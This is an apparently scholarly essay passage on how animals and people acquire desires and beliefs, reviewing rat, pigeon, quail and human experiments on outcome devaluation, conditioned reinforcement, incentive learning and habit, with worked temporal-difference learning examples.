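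People may use something of this kind. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, consider the evidence strong but say it is still unknown how people acquire these predictions. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual apartment or bar. Participants learned the best path to a reward. They then started from partway along, discovered a change, and finally chose again from the beginning.

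Many of the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task switched paths correctly when a reward had changed. When the connections between places had changed, the players switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. A successor representation predicts this pattern. But the players also did well when a new reward appeared somewhere they had rarely been, which the standard version does not predict. Musial and colleagues think the players had probably stored predictions of where they would end up if they chose at random, which would give rarely visited places more weight. The researchers could not rule out that the players were planning but learned about rewards faster than about connections, though the players' quick responses after the connections changed are some evidence against this.

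The researchers had expected high-risk drinkers to rely more on successor representations, especially in the bar, but this group did not. Both groups seemed to rely less on these stored predictions in the bar and more on simple cached values. If so, how a person's desire responds to change depends partly on where they are.

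## Whether desire for a means outlives the value of its end

In the example of the two passages, the planner gave up on the juice as soon as it became worthless, while the cached learner made three more trips. Psychologists have been giving rats similar tests since the early 1980s. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then put the rats off the food and let them press the lever again, but withhold the food so that the rats cannot learn from getting something they no longer want.

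### Pressing for food after short and long training

In 1982 the psychologist C. D. Adams reported that practice affects whether rats keep pressing a lever for food that has since been paired with illness. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after Adams paired the food with illness, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses carried on much as before. Many psychologists concluded that an action starts out as a way of getting something and turns into a habit with repetition.

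*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports a less consistent pattern. In daily half-hour sessions, 32 rats learned to press a lever that earned them a pellet about once a minute. Before each test, a rat had an hour to eat its fill of either the training pellets or ordinary lab food. If it pressed less after filling up on pellets than after lab food, its pressing depended on how much it wanted the pellets. In a further test, the rats could choose between the lever they knew and an unfamiliar one.

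| Training sessions | Rats | Pressed less when full of pellets | Preferred the familiar lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | No | Not reliably |
| 8 | 11 | No | Yes |
| 16 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 31 | The same 10 | No | Yes, almost exclusively |

Iguchi and colleagues suggest that the least trained rats were still exploring. They pressed either lever, which a rat with a fixed habit would not do, but they had not yet learned what the presses were for.

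The early results may reflect a low rate of pressing. The rats with two or eight sessions pressed no more when they still wanted pellets than the rats with sixteen sessions did when full of them, so they had little room to press less. Iguchi and colleagues also point out that other researchers have found rats responding to the value of food after very little training. Iguchi's team used an albino strain that may learn slowly, and they fed the rats until they were full, whereas many earlier experimenters had made them ill. The lack of an effect after 31 sessions rests on only ten rats, so it is weaker evidence of habit than it appears in the table.

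If a rat's behavior doesn't change when its food loses value, the rat might just be confused. For this reason, Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object to treating this lack of change as proof of habit, and they designed a test that a confused rat would fail. They trained 20 rats with two signals, each combining light and sound. Only the left lever worked during one signal and only the right lever during the other, but both delivered the same sucrose pellets. They then made half the rats ill after the rats ate the pellets. Those rats pressed about as much as the others, and they still chose the lever that matched the signal.

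In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine made one signal unreliable near the end of training, so that pressing produced food on only half of its appearances. Pairing the food with illness then reduced pressing during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. The same rats seem to have pressed one lever for the food and the other out of habit, a few minutes apart.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse may not want anything, so these experiments provide little evidence about associative desire. To find out whether a rat has come to want something besides the food, an experimenter has to let it work for that thing.

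### Working for a cue after the food has lost its value

Rigoli describes an experiment from *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005). Rats first saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water, which they did not have to do anything to get. The researchers then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. The rats got a lever only after this, and pressing it produced the cue but no sugar water. They still pressed it for the cue.

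A planner would not have done so, because it would have worked out that the lever leads to the cue and the cue leads to sugar water, which is now worth nothing. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

The rats first pressed this lever after sugar water had lost its appeal, so their pressing could not have been a habit left over from when they liked it. If they had learned to press earlier, the sugar water might have reinforced a habit that outlasted its own value. Pressing also never produced sugar water, only the cue, so whatever made pressing worthwhile must have come from the cue or from something the cue called up.

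Burke, Franz and colleagues ran a similar test with 11 rats in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007). The rats learned that one cue came before flavoured sucrose pellets and that a control cue did not. Some of them then ate the pellets in their home cages and immediately received lithium chloride, which made them ill. This was repeated until they refused the pellets. The others received the pellets and the lithium chloride on different days, so they felt just as ill but had no reason to connect the illness with the pellets.

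For the test, the researchers removed the food cup and gave each rat a lever and a chain. About every other time a rat worked one of them, it produced the food cue for one second. The other produced the control cue in the same way. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue, and making them averse to the pellets made no detectable difference.

With only 11 rats, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of devaluation, and even the preference for the food cue was only just significant (p = 0.043). But the result recurred in a second experiment, which compared 12 intact rats with 12 that had damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning. The intact rats worked for the food cue whether or not the pellets had been devalued. The rats with damage learned to expect food after the cue as well as the intact rats did, but worked no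 harder for the food cue than for the control cue. Apparently, learning that a cue predicts food is not enough to make rats work for the cue.

### Whether the food had really lost its value

All of this assumes that the rats no longer wanted the food when they were tested. Research on sign-tracking gives a reason to doubt it. When a lever slides into the box shortly before food arrives, some rats go to the place where the food will appear. Others go to the lever and handle it, even though touching it has no effect on the food. A rat may even lick a cue that has come before something to drink. Fernando, Murray and Milton's *The amygdala* (2013) calls going to the food's location goal-tracking and going to the cue sign-tracking. The sign-tracking rat looks a lot like Papineau's animal hurrying towards the rock.

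Several experimenters had reported that rats keep sign-tracking (approaching a cue that signals food) after the food has lost its value. Amaya, Stott and Smith found that this depends on where the rats learn to dislike the food. The rats approached the lever that served as the cue much less when the dislike carried over to the test box, but as readily as before when it did not. A rat may refuse pellets in its home cage and still like them in the test box, in which case its interest in the cue has not outlasted the food's value.

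The same doubt applies to Burke's rats, which learned in their home cages to dislike the pellets, but it can't explain every case of persistence. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats that had been ill after eating a food avoided it in the test box too, but pressed the lever for it no less. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats kept pressing the lever at the usual rate but visited the food tray less in the same session, which suggests that their loss of interest in the food had carried over to the test box.

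Checking that a rat eats less may not be enough either. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, Parkes, Marchand and colleagues (2016) tested rats five hours after they had eaten their fill. The rats still ate less of the food than usual but no longer pressed less for it. A slight loss of appetite might therefore reduce how much a rat eats but be too weak to change what it works for. Making a rat ill until it refuses the food altogether, as Burke's group did, is safer in this respect.

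### What the cue calls to mind

A rat that is sick of banana pellets might still like something about them, such as the crunch, and the cue might remind it of that. The rat would then be working for a reminder of something it still wants. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* summarises a distinction by the psychologist Jerzy Konorski that is useful for this problem. Some learned responses suit the particular reward, such as chewing or licking at a signal for food. Others, such as approaching, are much the same for any reward and reflect a general sense that something good is coming.

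Burke and colleagues tried to create a cue that would call up a particular food without the general sense of something good. Five rats first learned that one light predicted banana pellets, for example, and another predicted grape pellets, which they liked equally well. The researchers then added a different sound to each light and followed both combinations with banana pellets. The rats already expected banana after the banana light, so the sound added to it gave them no new information. After the grape light they expected an equally good food, so the sound added to that light signalled only a change in flavour. If animals learn from prediction errors, this second sound should have become linked to banana but gained little value of its own.

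The rats worked about as hard for the flavour sound as for the banana light, and harder than for the uninformative sound. So a cue can reward behaviour just by calling a particular food to mind. But in a related study from the same laboratory, rats that had gone off the food stopped working for a flavour sound entirely.

This counts against the idea that some leftover attraction, such as the crunch, kept the other rats working for an ordinary food cue. The flavour sound should also have reminded rats of the crunch, yet it became worthless to them. Incomplete devaluation is also less likely, because the loss of value clearly carried over to the test box in the related study. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares separate experiments with few animals. In the related study, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, stopped rats from working for the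 flavour sound but not for a normally trained cue, so the two cues apparently reward behaviour through partly different mechanisms.

The rats lost interest in the flavour sound when they lost their desire for the food, as expected of a reasoned desire. Their interest in an ordinary food cue was more like an associative desire. An ordinary cue presumably also calls the food to mind, but it can hold the rats' interest without doing so.

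Another way to weaken a cue's connection with food is to put a second cue between the two. In second-order conditioning, an animal might learn that a light comes before food, and then, in sessions without any food, that a tone comes before the light. Rigoli describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which animals trained this way lost their desire for the food. They then stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Burke and colleagues credit Rescorla and Peter Holland with a similar finding in 1975.

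The cue closer to the food loses its effect while the more distant one keeps it. This seems odd, because a planner would lose interest in both, and a learner with only cached values would lose interest in neither. Rigoli suggests that the animals treated the light partly as a sign of food and partly as good in itself, but treated the tone, which had never come before food, only as good in itself.

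It is more accurate to say that the tone kept its effect than that the animals still wanted it, because they were responding to the tone, not working to hear it. The tone may have become linked directly to the excitement or movements that the light used to produce. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether animals will work for a cue like the tone after the food has lost its value. Experiments with electric shock leave the same gap. After researchers repeatedly showed rats the first cue without the shock, the rats stopped fearing it but still reacted fearfully to the second cue.

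### Cues that spur on other actions

A cue can also affect actions that have never produced it. Suppose rats learn in some sessions that a sound means sucrose, and in others that one lever earns sucrose and another earns pellets. If the sound then plays while both levers are available, the rats press the sucrose lever much more and the pellet lever a little more. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. The increase in pressing for the same food is called specific transfer, and the smaller increase for a different food is called general transfer. Fernando and colleagues describe work in which damage to one part of the amygdala removed the specific effect and damage to another part removed the general one.

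In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022) tested which effects survive when rats are full. To study the general effect, they taught 24 rats that a sound predicted one food and that pressing a lever earned another. Eight rats were tested hungry, and the sound made them press more. Before their test, another eight spent an hour eating the food that the sound predicted, and the last eight spent an hour eating a food that was not used in training. The sound still sent both of these groups to the food tray, but it did not make them press more, so being full removed the general effect whichever food the rats had eaten.

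The specific effect survived in the other 32 rats, which had learned that two sounds signalled two different foods and that two levers earned them. Even when the rats were full of one or both foods, each sound made them favour the lever for the food it signalled. This is hard to see as a choice based on wanting the food. *Triggering Avoidance* reviews possible explanations. In Rescorla's view, the sound calls the food to mind, and the thought of the food sets off the response whether or not the animal wants it. Others think devaluation affects only what the animal knows about the particular food and leaves the cue's power to motivate intact.

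These results seem to contradict Burke's. In her experiments, a cue's general value survived devaluation, but its link to a particular food lost its power. Lingawi found the reverse. The difference in the general effects may come from how the researchers devalued the food. Burke's rats had gone off one kind of pellet but were still hungry, while Lingawi's were full. A cue's general value may depend on hunger rather than on the food that gave the cue that value. If so, Burke's rats might have stopped working for their cue after a good meal. In an earlier study by Holland, rats kept the general effect after going off the food, which fits this explanation if they were still hungry.

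The specific effects are harder to reconcile. Burke and colleagues suggest that an animal uses different brain circuits when it works to produce a cue than when a cue prompts an action it already knows. This is plausible, because a cue can bring an action to mind without being something the animal wants.

The general effect also raises the possibility that rats worked for Burke's food cue only because it excited them. Excitement alone should have made them work both the lever and the chain, but they preferred whichever one produced the food cue. This answers the simplest version of the objection. But the cue appeared just after a response, when the rat was still beside the lever or chain it had used, and an excited rat might well repeat that response. An experimenter could test this by giving a second group the same cues at the same moments as the first, regardless of what the second group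 was doing. If the second group responded just as much, the first group had not been responding to get the cue.

### From a cached value to a goal

Rigoli uses these experiments to explain how people and animals acquire new ends. He proposes that classical conditioning first gives a neutral stimulus a cached value. Then, when the animal has to decide what to do, this value enters its reward function, which stores a number for how desirable each outcome is in itself. The animal can then plan how to get the stimulus, as the mixed agent planned its way to the lit room.

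For the first step he gives a standard rule named after Rescorla and Allan Wagner, which amounts to the temporal-difference rule for a state that leads to nothing further. If sugar water is worth 10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the cue gains value just as the lit room did and is worth 9.375 after four pairings. Making the animal ill in its home cage doesn't change the cue's value. Suppose pressing a lever produces the cue half the time. By the planner's rule, each press is worth 0.5 × 9.375, or about 4.7, even though the sugar water is now worth 0.

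Someone might object that a reward function contains basic values by definition, so a cached value can't be part of it. Rigoli replies that this definition would rule out learning what to value. He is right that a definition should not settle the question, but his evidence for the second step is weaker than for the first. A learner with only cached values would also learn to press when pressing produces the cue. The cue's appearance would produce a prediction error that strengthened pressing, even if the learner wasn't pressing in order to see the cue.

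To test the second step, an experimenter could apply outcome devaluation to the cue itself. Rats might learn to press a lever for one cue and pull a chain for another. The experimenter would then make one cue unpleasant while the lever and chain were out of reach. If the rats immediately avoided the response that used to produce that cue, they had been working for the cue as a goal. *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value* reports a result that challenges Rigoli on this point. Rats worked more for a signal that only indicated when another cue would bring food than for that other cue alone. Their preference persisted when the researchers manipulated the signal's value. An animal with the signal in its reward function should have taken the change into account.

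The two-step proposal also implies that the desire should fade during the test, since the cue keeps appearing without food. With the numbers above, one appearance would cut the cue's value from 9.375 to about 4.7, and a second to about 2.3. Animals do eventually stop working for such cues. Yet in Burke's second experiment, the intact rats' preference for the food cue grew over three days. This result does not refute the proposal, because a much lower learning rate would slow the loss and the rats were still learning which response produced which cue. But it does mean that the simple rule does not fully explain how long an acquired value lasts.

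Rigoli mentions two unknowns. An animal that stops responding to a cue in one place may start again in another, which suggests that the cue's value had not disappeared, but no one has established whether this also happens when animals work for cues. A cue may also have to come before food many times before it can keep its value without the food, just as Adams's rats needed long training before they ignored the loss of value.

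Money makes a poor test of the proposal, although writers since Gay have treated it as the obvious example. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that a cue paired with several rewards, as money is, would become more valuable than a cue paired with one. Rigoli finds at best modest experimental support for this, and has suggested that a cue's value depends instead on how many different situations it leads to reward in. In either case, someone who no longer wants one thing that money buys can still want money for everything else, without any associative desire for it. Parkinson's experiment avoids this problem because its cue had only ever led to sugar water.

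## Whether flexible choice shows belief

The rats that went off the food were slow to stop working for a cue. But rats can also use an old skill for a new purpose without practice, which leads some psychologists to credit them with beliefs. Anthony Dickinson, who proposed the test for belief and desire with Heyes, published the most disputed example with G. R. Dawson in 1988 and 1989. Papineau thinks association can explain it.

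### From hunger to thirst

Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned dry food pellets and the other earned a sucrose solution, both of which satisfy hunger. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and measured lever pressing while neither reward was available. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, report that the thirsty rats pressed more if the lever had earned sucrose than if it had earned pellets, but only when they had already had a chance to consume both rewards while thirsty.

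The rats could have had this experience away from the lever and chain. Papineau describes the version in which the chain earned the sucrose, and points out that neither these rats nor their ancestors had ever relieved their thirst by pulling a chain.

Neither a habit nor a single cached value for each action can explain the preference. Both actions had produced food when the rats were hungry, and the rats learned nothing about sucrose during the test. They must have stored something about which action produced which reward.

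### Two facts or two dispositions

Dickinson's explanation is that the rats combined two facts. They learned in training that pulling the chain produces sucrose solution, and later that the solution quenches thirst. They inferred from these facts that a thirsty rat should pull the chain.

Papineau agrees that the rats made this inference but denies that they needed explicit, sentence-like representations to make it. In his view, the rats came to want sucrose itself because it came before relief from hunger during training. Getting sucrose then rewarded them for pulling the chain, so they became disposed to pull it whenever they wanted sucrose. After they drank it while thirsty, thirst could also trigger this desire. During the test, thirst made them want sucrose, and wanting sucrose made them pull the chain, much as a predator could make Papineau's primate want apples and so shake a tree.

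Papineau passes quickly over a difficulty. A hungry rat in training presumably wanted both pellets and sucrose each time it pulled the chain. If getting sucrose strengthened the link between pulling and everything the rat wanted, the rat would later be just as ready to pull when it wanted pellets as when it wanted sucrose. So pulling has to become linked only to the desire it satisfied. A learning process could work this way, but the rat would then have to keep track of which reward followed which action, and that is a large part of what Dickinson credits it with.

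Dickinson has also moved somewhat closer to Papineau's view. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes a later model by Sanne de Wit and Dickinson, in which thinking of an outcome can trigger the response associated with it. This is rather like being disposed to pull the chain when one wants sucrose. The model also links the response back to its outcome. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a rat about to pull the chain can expect sucrose, and what else it can do with that expectation.

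Making the sucrose repellent would not show whether a rat has a belief about what the chain does. A rat acting on such a belief would stop pulling, but so would Papineau's rat, which is only disposed to pull when it wants sucrose. An experimenter would need a situation in which the rat could use its information without wanting sucrose. Suppose the rat learns elsewhere that the smell of sucrose attracts an aggressive rival, and then has to squeeze past the chain to reach its nest. Any tug on the chain will release some sucrose. Papineau's rat would have no reason to be careful. If a rat took care not to touch the chain on its first trip, that would be good evidence that it has a belief about what the chain does.

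### Learning by watching

Papineau's rats learn what an action produces by doing it and getting the reward, so learning from observation might seem to offer another test of his reading. Papineau and Heyes discuss an experiment of this kind, in which Akins and Zentall (1998) let Japanese quail watch another quail work a lever with either its beak or its feet. When their turn came, the observers tended to use the same method if they had seen the other bird get food, but not if they had seen it get nothing.

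The observers' pecking could be explained without supposing that they wanted food and had worked out how to get it. Quail are sociable and often eat together, so the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding in itself. If watching a bird peck also gives the observer a slight urge to peck, then seeing that bird eat would reinforce that urge. The observer would learn to peck without forming any belief about what pecking achieves.

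Papineau and Heyes suggest a further experiment. Pecking and stepping would produce two foods that looked different but tasted equally good, and the observers would fill up on one of them before their turn. If they had acquired only an urge to peck or step, this should make no difference. If they did less of the action that produced the food they had filled up on, they must have connected each action with its food. That would rule out the simplest associative explanation, but the connection could still be an association, since an animal's loss of interest in a food might suppress the action it associates with that food.

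Associative explanations can also cover complex behaviour. *What can associative learning do for planning?* applied a computer model of associative learning to two well-known studies of planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and the other with ravens. The model reproduced the main patterns in the animals' choices. The paper concludes that association remains a candidate explanation. That is suitably cautious, because a model can reproduce an animal's choices without working as the animal does.

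In *Simple minds*, Heyes warns against both "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative explanations, and "simple-mindedness", the assumption that they are better by default than more cognitive ones. Papineau has shown that Dickinson was too quick to conclude that the rats were more than associative systems, but not that the rats work as Papineau describes.

### Learning what a drink is worth

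Strangely, the rats had to drink sucrose while thirsty before they would work for it, even though they had drunk it many times when hungry and it was obviously a liquid. Dickinson and Dawson called this step incentive learning. An animal often has to experience a reward in a new state of need before its value in that state can guide what the animal does.

Lopez and colleagues looked for the same thing in rats that became less thirsty. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between thirsty days and days with unlimited water. Half tried a flavoured drink only on thirsty days, and the other half only on days with unlimited water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group had as much water as they liked. Pressing the lever produced nothing during the test.

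| When they first tried the drink | State at the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty, but they had never had the drink when they weren't thirsty, and they pressed the lever as hard as ever. With eight rats in each row, the differences among the lower three rows were not reliable. In a later session the lever delivered the drink again, and both groups with plenty of water pressed at about three quarters of their training rate. The rats in the second row therefore slowed down once they could taste the drink.

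Another 36 rats each tried one drink while thirsty and a different one while not thirsty. They then learned, while thirsty, to get one drink by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. When they had unlimited water, they worked less for the drink they had tried when not thirsty than for the other. They had earned both drinks in the same box, so a general loss of interest in the box cannot explain this. The drink's new value affected the particular action that had produced it. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues repeated the basic finding with food pellets and rats that became less hungry, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

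Incentive learning may not always be necessary. Balleine and Dickinson found that pairing sucrose with illness made rats work less for it only if they tasted it again before the test, but Rescorla later published results that cast doubt on this.

If a rat needs to experience sucrose while thirsty before it can pass the test, that doesn't necessarily count against belief. A rat without that experience may be right about what the chain produces but wrong about how much that is now worth to it. It would then fail the test even though it had a good means-end belief. Dickinson once made much the same mistake. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged. He certainly believed that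 going to the market was a way to get watermelon, but he hadn't yet learned that he no longer liked it.

The experiments suggest that rats store the value of a reward instead of working it out from what the reward is like. If so, rats resemble the mixed agent, which plans its way to the lit room but takes the room's value from past experience. A rat could have a reasoned desire to pull the chain that rests on an associative desire for sucrose, and Dickinson and Papineau would then each have described part of the process.

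### Hungry at the tray but not at the lever

In 1992 Balleine found that hunger can affect two parts of a rat's search for food differently. *Preference vs Aversion*, a philosophy lecture, describes rats that learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full and had never eaten it while hungry. When Balleine later tested them hungry, they pressed no more than rats that were still full, but they put their heads into the food tray more often. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but mostly left the tray alone.

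The lecture concludes that an animal's hunger for a food and its desire for that food can each occur without the other. This conclusion depends on treating lever presses as the sign of desire and visits to the tray as the sign of hunger. Balleine's reason for treating them differently was that simply approaching a source of food is mainly a product of classical conditioning. Hunger might affect approach directly, whereas it affects an action such as pressing only after the animal has learned what the food is worth.

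One could equally say that the rat has two conflicting desires. I doubt the wording matters much, but the result makes it harder to infer an animal's beliefs from a single sensible response. Someone who watched only the tray would think these rats understood how their needs had changed, while someone who watched only the lever would think they didn't.

### Wanting salt for the first time

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an even quicker response to a new need in 2013. Their rats had never been short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. Eight seconds later it withdrew, and a device squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the water and learned to avoid the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

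The experimenters then gave the rats injections that caused a severe need for salt. The next time the lever appeared, without any salt water, the rats rushed over and gnawed it. They had never been in this state before, so they had never enjoyed salt in it.

A cached value cannot explain the change. The rats' experience with the lever had all been unpleasant, so its cached value should have been well below zero, and would have risen only after something good followed the lever. The lever must have brought the salt to mind in enough detail for the new need to change how the rats responded. But this doesn't require a belief about means, because nothing the rats did had ever produced the salt. Classical conditioning can evidently carry information about what is coming, though psychologists have often treated it as a matter of cached values alone.

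One researcher has proposed that these rats did not need incentive learning, though Dickinson's did, because of how soon and how directly the reward followed. On this proposal, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem already treat salt as good when the body lacks it. These circuits have little access to what the animal has learned, but they do receive short-range predictions of bodily events, such as an expectation of salt in the mouth. These predictions fade rapidly with delay or distraction. A learned sense of whether a plan is good predicts much further ahead, but it depends on what has been good before.

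The salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, so the innate circuits would have received a strong prediction. Dickinson's rats, by contrast, had to press the lever or pull the chain, go to the tray and open a flap before they could drink. When they were deciding whether to act, the prediction of drinking would have been too weak to affect the innate circuits.

The proposal also fits Balleine's rats, since they could eat a moment after opening the flap. Later experiments found that incentive learning matters only a little for actions with almost immediate results and more for actions with later results. But the proposal is still one researcher's reconstruction, and other explanations are possible. The flap may have smelled of food, or the kind of learning may matter more than the delay, as Balleine's explanation implies.

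An experimenter could separate these explanations by leaving half a minute between the lever and the salt. If delay matters, rats that had learned to avoid the lever should be much less eager to approach it once they need salt. If classical conditioning matters instead, they should approach it about as eagerly as Robinson and Berridge's rats did, provided they had avoided it about as strongly beforehand.

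### When pecking cancels the food

Pigeons can be very bad at using the effects of their actions to guide their behavior. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins briefly lit a disc, called a key, before giving pigeons grain, which came whether or not the pigeons pecked the key. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 birds pecked it at some point in 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40. Control birds that did not see the light before the food did not reliably peck.

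A pigeon that has pecked at a light and then eaten might have come to believe that pecking brings food. Experimenters can test this with an omission schedule, in which food follows the light only if the pigeon does not peck. A pigeon that pecks in order to eat should learn to stop.

*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* describes an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pecking a lit key cancelled the food that would otherwise have followed. Only one pigeon collected more than 90% of the available food. The others never stopped pecking completely and lost a good deal of it. A computer model with two learning systems could reproduce the behavior of both the successful pigeon and the others, but needed different settings for each. So even the successful pigeon may have succeeded without a belief about what pecking did.

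Heyes and Dickinson use the pattern of pecking over time to argue that the peck does not depend on a belief about its effects. In the record they show of one pigeon over 40 trials, the bird began by pecking on every trial, because the light had previously always come before food, and it got no food. The light therefore stopped being a signal for food, and the pecking died away. Once the bird had stopped, food followed the light again, so the light regained its attraction and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

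The learning rule for the cue and the sugar water produces the same reversals. Suppose the food has a value of 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the pigeon pecks whenever the light's value is above 4.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | What the pigeon does | Food? | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Pecks | No | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | Pecks | No | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | Holds back | Yes | 6.25 |
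| 4 | 6.25 | Pecks | No | 3.125 |
| 5 | 3.125 | Holds back | Yes | 6.56 |

The real pigeon's cycles were much longer. Slower learning alone would not lengthen them, because the value would decline for a long time at first and then hover around 4. Something else would have to explain the longer cycles, perhaps a reluctance to start again after stopping. But the rule does explain why each change leads to the opposite one.

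A belief about pecking would not explain why the pigeon started pecking again. As Allen and Bekoff suggested, occasional food might sustain a false belief in an animal that never stops pecking. But this pigeon did stop, and then received food on trials when it had not pecked, which is about as clear a sign as it could get that pecking was unnecessary. Those trials restored the pecking, through what Heyes and Dickinson call the bird's exposure to "the very success of response inhibition".

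The pigeon kept returning to the wrong behaviour because its pecking followed the value of the light, not a cached value for pecking. Suppose it had instead cached values for its own actions, with 10 for pecking and 0 for holding back. Two failed pecks would lower the value of pecking to 2.5. If the pigeon then happened to hold back once, the food would raise the value of holding back to 5, which is now the higher value, so the pigeon would settle on the right behaviour.

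The cycles count only against the idea that the pigeon pecks because of what it believes pecking does. The pigeon may still believe that the light is a sign of food. It may also want the light, or it may simply respond to the light as it would to grain. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether the bird would walk round a barrier to reach the light.

### When the food comes anyway

In contingency degradation, an experimenter still rewards an action as often as before but also gives the reward at other times, so the animal no longer gains by acting. *The three principles of action* treats changes of this general kind as a test for habit, because only a rat that presses a lever to get food should stop.

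Psychologists often measure the difference an action makes as follows:

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

Here P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts, and P(O | not A) is its probability when the animal doesn't. Suppose a rat gets food in 20% of the minutes in which it presses and in none of the others. Then ΔP is 0.2. If food is worth 10, a minute of pressing is worth 2 and a minute of rest is worth 0. If free food then arrives in 20% of the minutes without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Pressing and resting are now both worth 2, but resting takes less effort.

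Pigeons often respond correctly when food stops depending on what they do. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reviews experiments in which pigeons first had to peck a key to get food that became available at intervals. The experimenters then delivered food at similar intervals whatever the birds did. In many of the experiments the birds then pecked much less, often hardly at all. They did so even though they had been pecking just before the food arrived, and Skinner had thought that such chance pairings with food could keep a useless action going, as a kind of superstition.

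This is some evidence that the pigeon on the omission schedule was capable of giving up a useless peck. The difference may be that its light signaled food on each trial, whereas a key that is always available is a poor signal of when food will come.

Contingency degradation, in which food comes whether or not the pigeon pecks, is weaker evidence that pigeons understand what pecking does. Many deliveries then follow something other than a peck, so a bird with a cached value for each action would gradually learn that other actions are followed by food just as often. Any test in which the animal can learn from the new arrangement by acting in it has the same weakness.

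Suppose a rat has earned pellets by pressing a lever and sucrose by pulling a chain. An experimenter could remove the lever and chain, give the rat free pellets in the box at the rate at which it used to earn them, and then return the lever and chain for a test without any food. A rat that relied only on cached values for pressing and pulling would behave as before, because those values would not have changed while the lever and chain were gone. A rat that could combine what it knew about the lever with what it had learned about the free pellets should press less from the start of the test and pull the chain as much as ever. The rat would have to be hungry, though, because one full of free pellets might press less because it no longer wanted them.

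## Evidence from people

Researchers can ask people what they believe, which they can't do with rats or pigeons. If someone keeps working for a thing, an experimenter can check whether the person thinks it leads to anything else. If conditioning in people works through beliefs, as the propositional account holds, the person should nearly always think it does. Most experiments, though, have looked for habits, which are simpler than acquired desires. They have tried to make people's actions habitual through long practice, as Adams seemed to do with rats.

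### Long practice

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success in people. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn two snacks, each paired with its own abstract picture. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Everyone then ate one snack until it no longer appealed. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing as before.

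Nine years later, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to find such an effect.

| What people worked for | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture |
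| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, a square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which people could prevent by pressing a left pedal. The right side worked the same way. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Pressing fell by 74 percentage points on that side and by 2 points on the other. The amount of practice made no reliable difference. In the coin game, the researchers announced a stock market crash that turned some coins into losses. People had only a second to respond to each picture, but they still responded mainly to the pictures that led to coins unaffected by the crash, however long they had practised.

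The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, with more people in each group. In both, people pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, by about as much after three days of training as after one. In the popcorn version, people who had trained for three days were more likely to agree that they pressed without having to remember to. So an action can feel more automatic to people, but they may still stop doing it just as readily when they lose interest in the result.

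The researchers also measured what people knew. Everyone in the two avoidance experiments could say which signal went with which outcome and which pedal prevented it, and scores in the coin game were close to perfect. This fits the propositional account well, because people knew what their actions were for and stopped acting when they no longer had a reason to.

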